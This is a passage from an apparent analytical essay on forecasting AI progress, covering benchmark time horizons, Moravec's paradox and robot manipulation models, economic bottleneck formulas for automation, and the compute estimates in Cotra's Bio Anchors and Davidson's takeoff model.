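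*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these results with what benchmarks predict. At 80% reliability, the time horizon he infers from benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for the same models in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates the horizons inside the companies at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Part of this gap may come from the tasks. METR's are self-contained and clearly specified, while an employee may give an agent a job that is badly described or impossible. A human colleague wouldn't complete 80% of those jobs either, but most paid work is also badly described some of the time.

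Even with that discount, Erdil's prediction about software looks right. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

Models are also improving quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two models. Those who used the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight.

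He was also right about mathematics. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had not managed to prove. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts, a small part of the release, because of a sign error.

### Judgement lags behind code

Models are weaker at deciding what research is worth doing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

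Other evaluators have reached similar conclusions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

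The evolutionary explanation does not easily account for this. Judging philosophical arguments and writing software are both recent skills in evolutionary terms, and neither did much to help people leave descendants. People also vary widely in their ability at both, so Erdil's reasoning about the brain gives no reason to expect machines to master one well before the other.

A simpler explanation is that computers can check code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, so developers need a quick and reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. For programs, they can run tests. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of checking is easy. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, makes the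 same point about law. A model can play millions of games of chess and learn who won each one, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which were good.

A defender of the evolutionary view could reply that judgement depends on older abilities, such as sensing what other people want. That may be true, but software engineers also have to understand what users want. If we call a new skill old whenever machines struggle with it, the evolutionary view no longer predicts anything.

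Erdil's other two early predictions also lack a clear test, which makes them hard to check. AI systems produce pictures, songs and long stories on request, which fits his prediction about art, but whether an AI novel is as good as a human one is partly a matter of taste. In management, he expected AI to remove bottlenecks while people kept the jobs. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's researchers, who still criticised their agents' judgement about research. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said an AI tool had helped produce key insights for its successor.

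### Time horizons in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons for software with those for other fields, including scientific questions, using a computer through its screen, and self-driving. In mid-2025, horizons for software and reasoning tasks ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes. Horizons for computer use were far shorter, by a factor of about 100 in preliminary results. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

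Epoch AI notes that people completed about 73% of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, with a median time of around 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

Horizons in different fields were growing at similar rates, and the hundredfold gap between software and computer use amounts to between six and seven doublings. If horizons double every four to seven months, the rates METR reported at the time, computer use would be about two to four years behind software. The delay could be shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks taking half an hour. Extending a horizon from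 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows the same pattern, much of the hundredfold gap lies in the range where horizons are easier to extend.

Clicking through menus is a recent skill, but it relies on sight, so its short time horizon could support either side. Self-driving is more informative. In the preliminary results, Tesla's self-driving system had a time horizon similar to those for software and mathematics contests, even though driving depends on the old skills of seeing and reacting. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* adds that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers.

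Automated driving still took a long time to develop. Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Driving also needs very little dexterity, because the computer controls the steering, accelerator and brakes, and its task is largely to avoid contact with other objects. A machine that sees well enough to drive may therefore still lack the dexterity to hold a wrench.

### Robots that handle objects

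Many of the newest robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually build one by adding a smaller network to a model already trained on images and text, called the backbone. The smaller network turns the backbone's output into movements.

In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same robot training to backbones ranging from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test of how well robots handle changes to familiar tasks, the largest succeeded 45.1% of the time and the smaller ones at most 31.3%, even though the tasks mostly involve picking things up and putting them somewhere else.

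A plumber has to work by touch under an unfamiliar sink, often on badly installed pipes, and a surgeon has to operate on a patient who bleeds and moves. If the best of these robot models can't reliably handle a changed arrangement of objects in a simulation, they are a long way from doing either job. So Erdil's predictions about which tasks AI would master late also look right, at least for now.

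### Whether robots lack compute, data or hands

Robots could be behind for several reasons. Moravec's explanation is that perceiving and moving need more compute than reasoning does. Other possible reasons are that robots have too little data, that their hands are poor, or that companies have spent far more on chatbots. If one of these other reasons is right, a forecaster can't infer much from robots' slow progress about how much compute perceiving and moving need.

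Language models have far more training data than robotics models. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movements, about 11 years of continuous recording. Developers commonly train language models on 10 trillion tokens or more, which a fast talker would need nearly 80,000 years to say.

More training data helps robot models. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates rose consistently and substantially as the training data, collected on nine types of robot, grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes training a model with 5 billion parameters on different fractions of about 20,000 hours of movements recorded with grippers. With only 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the model's errors on new recordings fell at first and then rose, which is a sign of overfitting, or memorising the examples instead of learning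 general patterns. Adding compute alone wouldn't have fixed this.

But larger models also help. When the same engineers trained models with 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters on all 20,000 hours, the larger ones predicted movements more accurately. If data had been the only limit, the extra size should have made little difference. *ScaleVLA* also suggests that size matters, but developers had already trained its backbones on images and text, so they probably differed in more than size. The largest may have done better because it had learned more about the world from that training.

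*RoboJEPA* (2026) relates performance to compute more directly. Its models predict what will happen next as a robot moves. The researchers counted the total FLOP used to train each model and took the lowest prediction error at each level of training compute. They then fitted curves to results from models with up to 2 billion parameters and picked the curve that best predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. An engineer can use such a curve to estimate how much better the predictions will get with ten times the compute, but not how much compute it takes to fix a sink, because nobody knows what prediction error would match a plumber's ability.

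Hardware seems to be a smaller obstacle for simple tasks than for skilled trades. If a person can do a job while operating the robot by remote control, or while holding its gripper, the gripper is good enough for that job. Some robot training data comes from such demonstrations. The gripper might fail this test for surgery or car repair, where people rely on touch and on fingers that can turn a small screw out of sight.

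Data may still not explain everything. A person awake for 16 hours a day reaches 100,000 hours of experience at about 17, and most 17-year-olds could learn to load any dishwasher. This fits Erdil's view that the brain has better algorithms for old skills. But the comparison is partly unfair to the robot, because a person practises with one body, has a sense of touch and can choose what to try next.

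### How much compute robot models use

The main danger for a forecaster is reading too much into the size of today's robot models. Suppose a model plans a short run of movements once a second, processing 500 tokens of images and instructions each time. At two FLOP per parameter per token, it needs 1,000 FLOP/s for every parameter it uses.

| Robot model | Parameters used | Running compute, in FLOP/s |
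|---|---|---|
| Smallest in *ScaleVLA* | 2 billion | 2e12 |
| Largest *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* model in the size comparison | 10 billion | 1e13 |
| Largest in *ScaleVLA*, if it uses a twentieth of its parameters | 28 billion | 3e13 |
| Largest in *ScaleVLA*, if it uses all of them | 552 billion | 6e14 |

The last two rows differ because DeepSeek, which made the largest backbone, has generally built its big models as mixtures of experts. The earlier DeepSeek-V3 used about a twentieth of its parameters for each token.

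The small models use less than the 6e13 FLOP/s estimated earlier for an hour-long software problem. This isn't evidence that manual work needs less compute than programming, because these robots don't do the work at a human level. Engineers probably kept the models small partly so that the robots could react quickly. Yu and colleagues got their largest model to plan each run of movements in a median of 216 milliseconds, so speed no longer rules out large models. At that speed, a robot could plan between four and five times a second, which would take up to 3e15 FLOP/s if the model used every parameter.

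If human-level manual work needs a model of that size, it will replace programming as the most demanding task measured so far, and the maximum rule will give a higher figure. But a model with 10 billion parameters might be enough once it is trained on a million hours of good data.

### Whether the pattern comes from selective examples

All of this assumes that the pattern is real, but *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested whether tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Tasks fall into four groups, depending on whether they are easy or hard for people and for machines, and researchers mostly talk about the two groups where people and machines differ. Nobody writes papers about tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, and few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting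 stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts.

Ignoring those groups can create a false pattern. If 100 tasks were split evenly among the four groups, whether people found a task easy wouldn't help predict whether a machine would. But if everyone forgot the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 50 would fit the paradox perfectly. People also remember the surprising cases better. According to VentureBeat, Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* notes that models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still can't reliably tell time". People repeat this contrast because it is memorable, but reading a clock is far too recent a skill to fit the evolutionary argument.

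The objection is convincing against the popular version of the paradox, which is about how hard tasks feel, but weaker against the version forecasters use, which is about how much compute the brain wastes. Measuring brightness is an old skill that needs almost no compute, but it presumably uses very little of the brain too, so the brain could still be efficient at it. Nobody can reliably predict stock prices with any amount of compute, so that task gives no estimate.

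The essay's account of computer vision also partly supports Moravec. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, by the 1980s. But machines didn't become good at recognising objects until around 2012, when researchers began running these networks on graphics chips. That was 15 years after chess programs reached the world champion's level. On the essay's account, a lack of compute held vision back, as one would expect if seeing needs a lot of compute.

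Erdil's list is harder to dismiss as selective, because he published it before the results were known. Still, it has only a few entries. Chatbots were already writing useful code in December 2024, while robots were struggling with laundry, so anyone who extended those trends for two years would have put software ahead of plumbing without thinking about evolution. The predictions would have been a stronger test if they had differed from that obvious guess.

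A fairer test would start from a broad list of tasks that nobody had chosen for being surprising. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the uneven abilities of AI models systematically, which would supply the AI results for the test. Biologists who didn't know those results could then rate how long ago each skill evolved and how much it mattered to survival. To be useful for estimating compute, the test would also have to record the smallest model that does each task as well as a person and how much data that model needed. Otherwise, poor performance caused by a lack of robot recordings could be mistaken for the effect of too few FLOP/s.

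## Which tasks AI must perform to transform the economy

AI systems now write software and prove theorems, but robots still have trouble handling everyday objects. Whether AI with these skills could transform the economy depends on how much of the economy's work it would have to do. Forecasters disagree about how much, partly because they are forecasting different outcomes.

### Three things to forecast

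Cotra's Bio Anchors defines transformative AI by its effect, a change about as large as the Industrial Revolution, and doesn't list the tasks that would cause it. But she still had to choose tasks to estimate how much compute was needed. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's summary of Bio Anchors for general readers, describes her as asking when developers could afford to train a model to do "the hardest tasks humans do". She assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains.

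The choice of task also affects training compute through the horizon length, which is the time one attempt at the task takes. A model learns from many attempts, and longer attempts use more compute. A person can tell a cat from a dog in a second but needs months to write a scientific paper. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, estimates that a one-month horizon is about five orders of magnitude longer than a ten-second one. Two tasks that need the same compute to run could therefore differ about 100,000-fold in training compute. The difference shrinks if developers can split a long task into short ones, for example by training a model to write the next sentence of an essay and then having it repeat that step. According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers of Bio Anchors found its treatment of this question more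 contentious than any other part.

Karnofsky forecasts a more specific kind of AI, which he calls PASTA, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advance. It would have to learn a science from textbooks as well as a student does, then ask new questions, run analyses and write papers. It would not have to do unrelated jobs, such as cutting hair or driving a bus.

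The most demanding target is AI that can do every job. Davidson comes close by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. "Cognitive" tasks include everything the brain does in a physical job, such as when a plumber looks under a sink and works out where the leak is. Only the work of the body is left out. His definition therefore includes the old skills of seeing and controlling movement, which PASTA might do without.

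### What happens when half the work is free

Suppose an economy produces only houses. Half of its workers draw plans, the other half build, and every house needs both kinds of work. If AI makes plans free and unlimited, the people who drew them can become builders. With twice as many builders, the economy produces twice as many houses, but AI that draws even better plans can't raise output further because the number of builders is the bottleneck.

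Most real tasks can replace each other to some extent. A builder with excellent plans wastes fewer bricks, for instance. Economists often represent this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (w₁y₁^ρ + w₂y₂^ρ + … + wₙyₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, and y₁ to yₙ are the amounts of each task that people and machines perform. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one and measure each task's importance. The parameter ρ sets how easily one task can make up for a shortage of another, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). When σ is close to zero, the economy needs its tasks in nearly fixed proportions, like plans and builders. When σ is above 1, a large enough supply of one task can compensate for a shortage of any other.

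If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term for a task shrinks to zero as the amount of that task grows without limit. Suppose AI performs a share x of equally weighted tasks in unlimited amounts, and all the workers it displaces spread evenly over the rest. Each remaining task then gets 1 ÷ (1 − x) times as many workers, and output rises by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − x))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Davidson uses the same formula, written in terms of ρ. His best guess for ρ is −0.5, or a σ of about 0.67, so automating half of all tasks would multiply output by between two and eight. Output would double if AI's output at each automated task only kept pace with the doubled output of the tasks that people still do, and would rise eightfold if AI's output were unlimited.

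The formula also gives the share of tasks that AI would have to automate to reach a given level of output. The last column below uses a tenfold rise in output as a rough stand-in for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

| Elasticity σ | Output if AI automates 34% of tasks | Output if AI automates 50% | Share AI must automate for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 90% |
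| 0.3 | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times | 68% |
| 0.67 | 3.5 times | 8 times | 54% |
| 0.75 | 5.3 times | 16 times | 44% |

The simple formula leaves out machines and buildings, which would also run short. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without more equipment would raise output only about sixfold, although it would speed up research on computer hardware about a hundredfold.

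### How easily tasks replace each other

Much depends on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates can overstate how interchangeable tasks are, because firms can also replace workers by automating more tasks, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on σ.

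They also note that the share of business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000, even though computing power in the American economy has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce that pattern, because a task that becomes abundant loses value relative to tasks that stay scarce.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if AI performed all cognitive work in unlimited amounts. They assume that this work earns a third of national income and that displaced workers don't move to other tasks. Output would rise by less than 20% if the elasticity σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its former level if σ is 0.75. Unlimited software alone, which is about 2% of the economy, would raise output by only about 2% if σ is 0.5. Moving displaced workers to other tasks would increase these gains, but at low elasticities they would still fall far short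 of an industrial revolution.

In the longer simulations, AI also helps to produce new ideas, which speed up automation. Growth still explodes only once machines can do the last essential tasks. If machines across the economy improve at their historical rate, growth reaches about 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income only means that the model has broken down, but the simulated outcomes still depend heavily on how fast machines improve.

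Their calibration is fragile, though. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly firms had automated tasks in the past. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, and justify this with Moravec's paradox. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate. The bottleneck formula doesn't depend on this calibration, so it is more reliable than the simulated growth rates.

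### How much work people can do remotely

An AI without a body could at most take over the work that people can do through a computer. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett estimated that share by having GPT-4o label the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and it classed 34% of the tasks as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, so such an AI would take over parts of many jobs and relatively few whole ones.

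An earlier study by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. Barnett attributes much of the difference to the pandemic, which lowered the standard for what counted as doing a job remotely. For example, doctors saw some patients by video who would have been better off in a clinic. For an economic forecast, the share of wages is probably more useful than the share of tasks, because it reflects what employers will pay for the work.

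Barnett calculates how much output would rise if AI multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and half of the displaced workers moved to in-person tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work is 0.5, output roughly doubles. If it is 10, output grows more than tenfold, and he considers that case more likely. One reason is that American output fell by only about 9% in early 2020, although around a third of workers had suddenly started working from home. Another is that published estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour suggest a value of about 4, after correcting for a bias toward publishing low values.

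The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high elasticity. The people who moved home mostly kept doing the same tasks in a different place, while nurses and warehouse staff kept going to work. Barnett acknowledges that the small drop in output could mean that more tasks were suitable for remote work than people had realised, not that remote tasks can replace in-person ones. Government support also kept spending up. And an elasticity that holds for small changes may not hold when remote work grows a thousandfold. A few extra planners might save a building firm some labour on site, but the firm would still need bricklayers however many planners it hired.

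If σ is below 1, the formula gives the most that remote work alone could raise output. For a tenfold rise, σ would have to be at least 0.82 if remote work makes up 34% of the total, or 0.73 if it makes up 46%. Both are well above the values that Jones and Tonetti consider realistic.

The shares may also be misleading. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that knowledge work can gain at most fivefold if a fifth of it has to stay human, and at most tenfold if a tenth does. Published estimates of the share that must stay human come from studies of how people currently spend their time, and none measures the minimum the work requires. Companies with cheap AI might reorganise in-person jobs so that much less of the work needs a person on the spot.

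### The case for automating research first

Bottlenecks matter less if AI can remove them. An AI that was good enough at research could work out how to build bricklaying robots, so it could transform construction without laying bricks itself. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes this as the usual story about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many growth models predict that the economy will grow by 20% a year or more once machines can do every task. If AI research quickly leads to such machines, research may be the only work that AI has to master first.

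The process would probably begin with AI research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson expects AI to automate this field before most others because it requires little physical work, provides plenty of code to train on, and is the work AI developers understand best. Once AGI exists, he expects companies to run enough copies of it to increase the labour going into AI software more than tenfold. The quality of AI software was doubling about once a year when he wrote, and he thinks the first doubling after AGI would take a month or less, with superintelligence following within a year.

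He used to worry that AI might automate 90% of tasks and then stall on the rest. He now expects that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would attract enough investment, and speed up AI research enough, to automate the last 10% soon after.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that AI researchers earn very high salaries, and that if the first AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them to replace the highest-paid people. Failure also matters less in research than in surgery, because one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones. Even if broad automation adds more to national income, governments competing for power may care more about chip design, weapons and AI itself.

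### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue the opposite in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimate that research and development (R&D), including its wider benefits, produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If AI can do both research and other work, most of its value should come from the other work.

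A company captures only a fraction of what its discoveries are worth to everyone else, so these figures may undervalue research. However, Erdil and Barnett's estimate already includes some of this wider value. They calculate that even if research caused all the growth that additional labour and equipment can't explain, a given percentage increase in research would raise output only about half as much as the same percentage increase in labour.

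Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. O*NET lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judge that only six require nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. Those five include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They therefore expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers.

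The bottleneck formula applies to research too. If the 14 tasks mattered equally and AI did the six reasoning tasks in unlimited amounts, medical research would go 1.75 times as fast with no substitution between tasks, and about 5.4 times as fast with Davidson's elasticity. Either speedup would help medicine a lot, but both are far below the hundredfold gains some people expect from AI scientists.

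AI research needs experiments, which run on chips. Erdil and Barnett argue that unlimited AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful work. They expect software efficiency to improve by less than a factor of ten before progress stalls if researchers and experiments substitute for each other about as well as workers and machines do in American manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.7.

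### Where the two cases conflict

The two sides partly answer different questions. Erdil and Barnett mainly ask where AI's value will come from, while the case for research concerns what would set off a transformation. Research could bring in little revenue and still make capable robots possible. The two sides do disagree about how far AI can improve itself before it needs more chips, factories and physical experiments.

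AI research could still speed up substantially under the pessimistic assumption. Suppose experiments account for half the cost of AI research and σ is 0.7. Unlimited AI researchers would then make research about five times as fast, so software that had doubled in quality every year would double about every ten weeks, until good ideas became harder to find. That could bring better robots forward by years. But someone would still have to collect training data from the physical world and build the robots, and faster software research alone would not make that work five times as fast.

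Events since 2025 favour the view that AI will automate AI research before it automates work more broadly. AI does a growing share of AI research, as Erdil himself predicted in 2024 for the abstract parts of that work. But agents still can't do the whole job, which is what Erdil and Barnett's argument is about. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum treats broad automation as a later result of automating research and doesn't claim that AI could skip physical work, so it differs from Erdil and Barnett mainly on the order of events.

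### Davidson's gap between 20% and 100%

Davidson uses a range of compute requirements instead of a single brain-based threshold, which would require a forecaster to assume that AI changes little before crossing it and a great deal afterwards. His best guess is that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, once a training run reaches 1e32 FLOP of effective compute, measured in 2020 algorithms, and all of them at 1e36 FLOP. He calls this difference of four orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap, and he interpolates to estimate the requirements for shares in between.

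In his model, better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending all increase effective compute. As AI automates more tasks, it raises output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which makes larger training runs possible.

Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible for the gap, and the evidence behind his best guess is thin. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolated test results suggest that language models will solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others. Evidence from biology suggests a smaller gap of about two orders of magnitude. If a 10% larger brain adds about five IQ points, a brain ten times as large would add about 120, which he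 thinks would be enough to cross the gap, and a model ten times as large might take 100 times as much compute to train.

The biological argument treats intelligence as a single scale, and Davidson admits that this ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. For example, calculators took over arithmetic with almost no compute, which IQ tests would not have predicted. If AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work by using its peculiar strengths, the increase in compute needed to do the hardest tasks could be much greater than two orders of magnitude.

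The top of the range is still based on the brain. To estimate the compute needed to do every cognitive task, Davidson multiplies Cotra's estimates for transformative AI by ten, because doing every task is harder than transforming the economy. He therefore spreads a brain-based figure over many tasks without estimating what each one needs. If the brain figure is 1,000 times too high, his requirement for full automation will also be too high.

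The brain's FLOP/s affect his forecast mainly through the training compute that Cotra derived from them. The compute needed to run an AGI matters less. He assumes that an AGI built with 2020 algorithms needs 1e16 FLOP/s to run, and by the time anyone could afford to train it, the world would have enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies.

### A running requirement for each task

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI development and the economy affect each other, goes further by giving each task its own running compute. Tasks form a line from 0, the easiest for AI, to 1, the hardest. As effective compute C rises from T ÷ 10^Δ to T, the share of tasks that AI can do rises from a starting value f₀ to 100%:

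share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) ÷ Δ

In GATE, T is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task. Δ is the gap, in orders of magnitude, between T and the compute at which AI can do only a starting share of tasks, f₀. GATE takes the idea of this gap from Davidson. If T is 1e36, Δ is 4 and f₀ is 10%, the gap runs from 1e32 to 1e36, and AI can do 55% of tasks at 1e34, halfway across on a log scale.

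The minimum running compute for the task at position i is 10^(γ₀ + γ₁i), where γ₀ sets the requirement for the easiest task and γ₁ sets how steeply the requirement rises with i. If the easiest task needs 1e12 FLOP/s and the hardest 1e16, a task in the middle needs 1e14. Dividing the compute assigned to a task by its requirement gives the number of "digital workers" doing it, so 1e20 FLOP/s would supply 100 million workers for the easiest task but 10,000 for the hardest. A model that is slightly too small for a task can still do it by using more running compute, up to a limit.

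GATE combines digital and human workers in a CES production function with σ below 1, so tasks that AI can't do always hold back output. Users can assume that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks or don't move at all, and can choose their own values for T and Δ. Epoch AI bases the starting point on data by setting f₀ so that spending on compute in the model matches its actual share of the economy. The other end of the line, where the hardest tasks are, has no comparable basis in data.

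Placing all tasks on a single line also fits poorly with Moravec's paradox. GATE doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, and developers advance along the line by adding effective compute. In the model, a robot that lacks training data for plumbing would look the same as one that lacks compute. GATE also leaves out AI's effect on research in general, so it can't be used to test whether automating research first would be enough to transform the economy.

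The earlier estimates of running compute for multiplication and software could replace some of the guesses, but nobody can make a similar estimate for rewiring an old house because no machine can do it yet.

### Matching the rule to the definition

The maximum rule fits forecasts of AI that can do every job, as long as the rule covers only paid work, such as surgery, and excludes skills that people practise only for pleasure. Until a machine can perform surgery, a forecaster has to rely on the efficiency rule, which may greatly overestimate the compute that surgery needs.

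The economic rule, applied to research, is the natural choice for Karnofsky's PASTA. If scientists keep doing the laboratory work, the compute figure should come from the most demanding intellectual task, and the earlier estimate of 6e13 FLOP/s for an hour-long software problem is a better starting point than any estimate derived from the retina. If AI has to run the laboratory too, the figure must also cover dexterity, and PASTA may need nearly as much compute as AI that can do every job.

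The economic rule also applies to Cotra's definition, but the cutoff depends on σ. A forecaster would rank paid tasks by the compute they need, work out what share AI must automate, and use the compute needed for the most compute-intensive task in that share. If σ is 0.5, AI must automate 68% of tasks to raise output tenfold. Remote work makes up less than half of the economy by every estimate above, so AI would also have to do a good deal of physical work or get other machines to do it.

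## How the choice of task changes forecast dates

Estimates of how much compute different tasks need can differ by a factor of a million or more, yet the resulting forecast dates usually differ by years because the compute that developers can afford grows exponentially. When growth is fast, it increases tenfold every year or two. Cotra described the Bio Anchors calculation in enough detail for a reader to change the task and see how far the date moves.

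### From the brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumes that the brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s and that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, or 1e16. She counts FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A model that reads 1,000 times as fast as a person can therefore use 1,000 times as many FLOP/s and still count as brain-sized.

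Next, she estimates how many parameters such a model would have. Most neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She expects a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, judging by how fast people talk, read and react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s per parameter. She settles on about 30, which implies 3e14 parameters, roughly the number of synapses in the brain.

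A model with more parameters needs more training examples. From theory and past training runs, Cotra estimates that the number of examples grows as about the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. The compute for each example also depends on the horizon length, so:

training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the model's running compute, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K is a constant that she sets to 1,700 in one calculation. With 3e14 parameters, the model needs about 6.5e14 examples. If F is 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and each example lasts 32 subjective seconds, training takes 1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14, or about 2e32 FLOP.

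Cotra runs the calculation with a probability distribution for each input and considers three ranges of horizon length. A summary by Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives slightly different results from hers.

| Horizon | Range | Midpoint | Cotra's median, in FLOP | Ho's summary, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 | 1e32 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3e34 | 3e34 |
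| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 | 1e37 |

The differences probably come from rounding. The midpoints are 1,000 times apart, so if the medium figure is 3e34, the others should be about 3e31 and 3e37, and someone keeping only the power of ten could round either up or down. The examples below use 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37. The single-value result of 2e32 is about seven times higher than 3e31, a small discrepancy in a forecast that spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

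### Whether economic tasks entered the estimate

Cotra explained in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast why she made the model ten times the size of a brain. She subtracted about one order of magnitude because a transformative model wouldn't have to be quite as powerful or versatile as a brain. She then added about two because human designs tend to be less efficient than what evolution produces. An eye, for example, is smaller than a camera, has more megapixels and takes less energy to make. Solar panels do convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but they cost far more to make.

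Economic tasks entered Cotra's estimate only as a rough tenfold reduction. She pictured a "virtual human" who could do what a remote worker does, about as well and as cheaply, and judged that something slightly less capable would be enough to transform the economy. She didn't list the tasks or estimate the compute for each. The reduction also fits poorly with Karnofsky's description of the target as the hardest tasks humans do, because a model that can do those tasks can leave out few human abilities. Carlsmith, whose report supplied Cotra's estimate of the brain's compute, also doubted that a tenfold reduction was possible.

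The hundredfold penalty for human design is more questionable. Eyes and leaves are the products of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, so comparing cameras and solar panels with them sets human designs against the best that evolution has produced. If Moravec is right that the brain is badly organised for reasoning, the penalty should be much smaller for mathematics than for vision, and perhaps there should be none. Without it, the model for abstract work would need 1e14 FLOP/s instead of 1e16. The right penalty therefore depends on the task, but Cotra applied the same one to all of them.

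Cotra also compared AI systems with animals of similar computing capacity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, DeepMind's StarCraft program uses about as much running compute as a honeybee's brain, and she thought the two were about equally impressive. The review questions what that could mean, with good reason. The program would beat any bee at StarCraft but lose to any bee at finding a flower and landing on it, so the result depends on which task the forecaster cares about.

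### Why training compute changes faster than running compute

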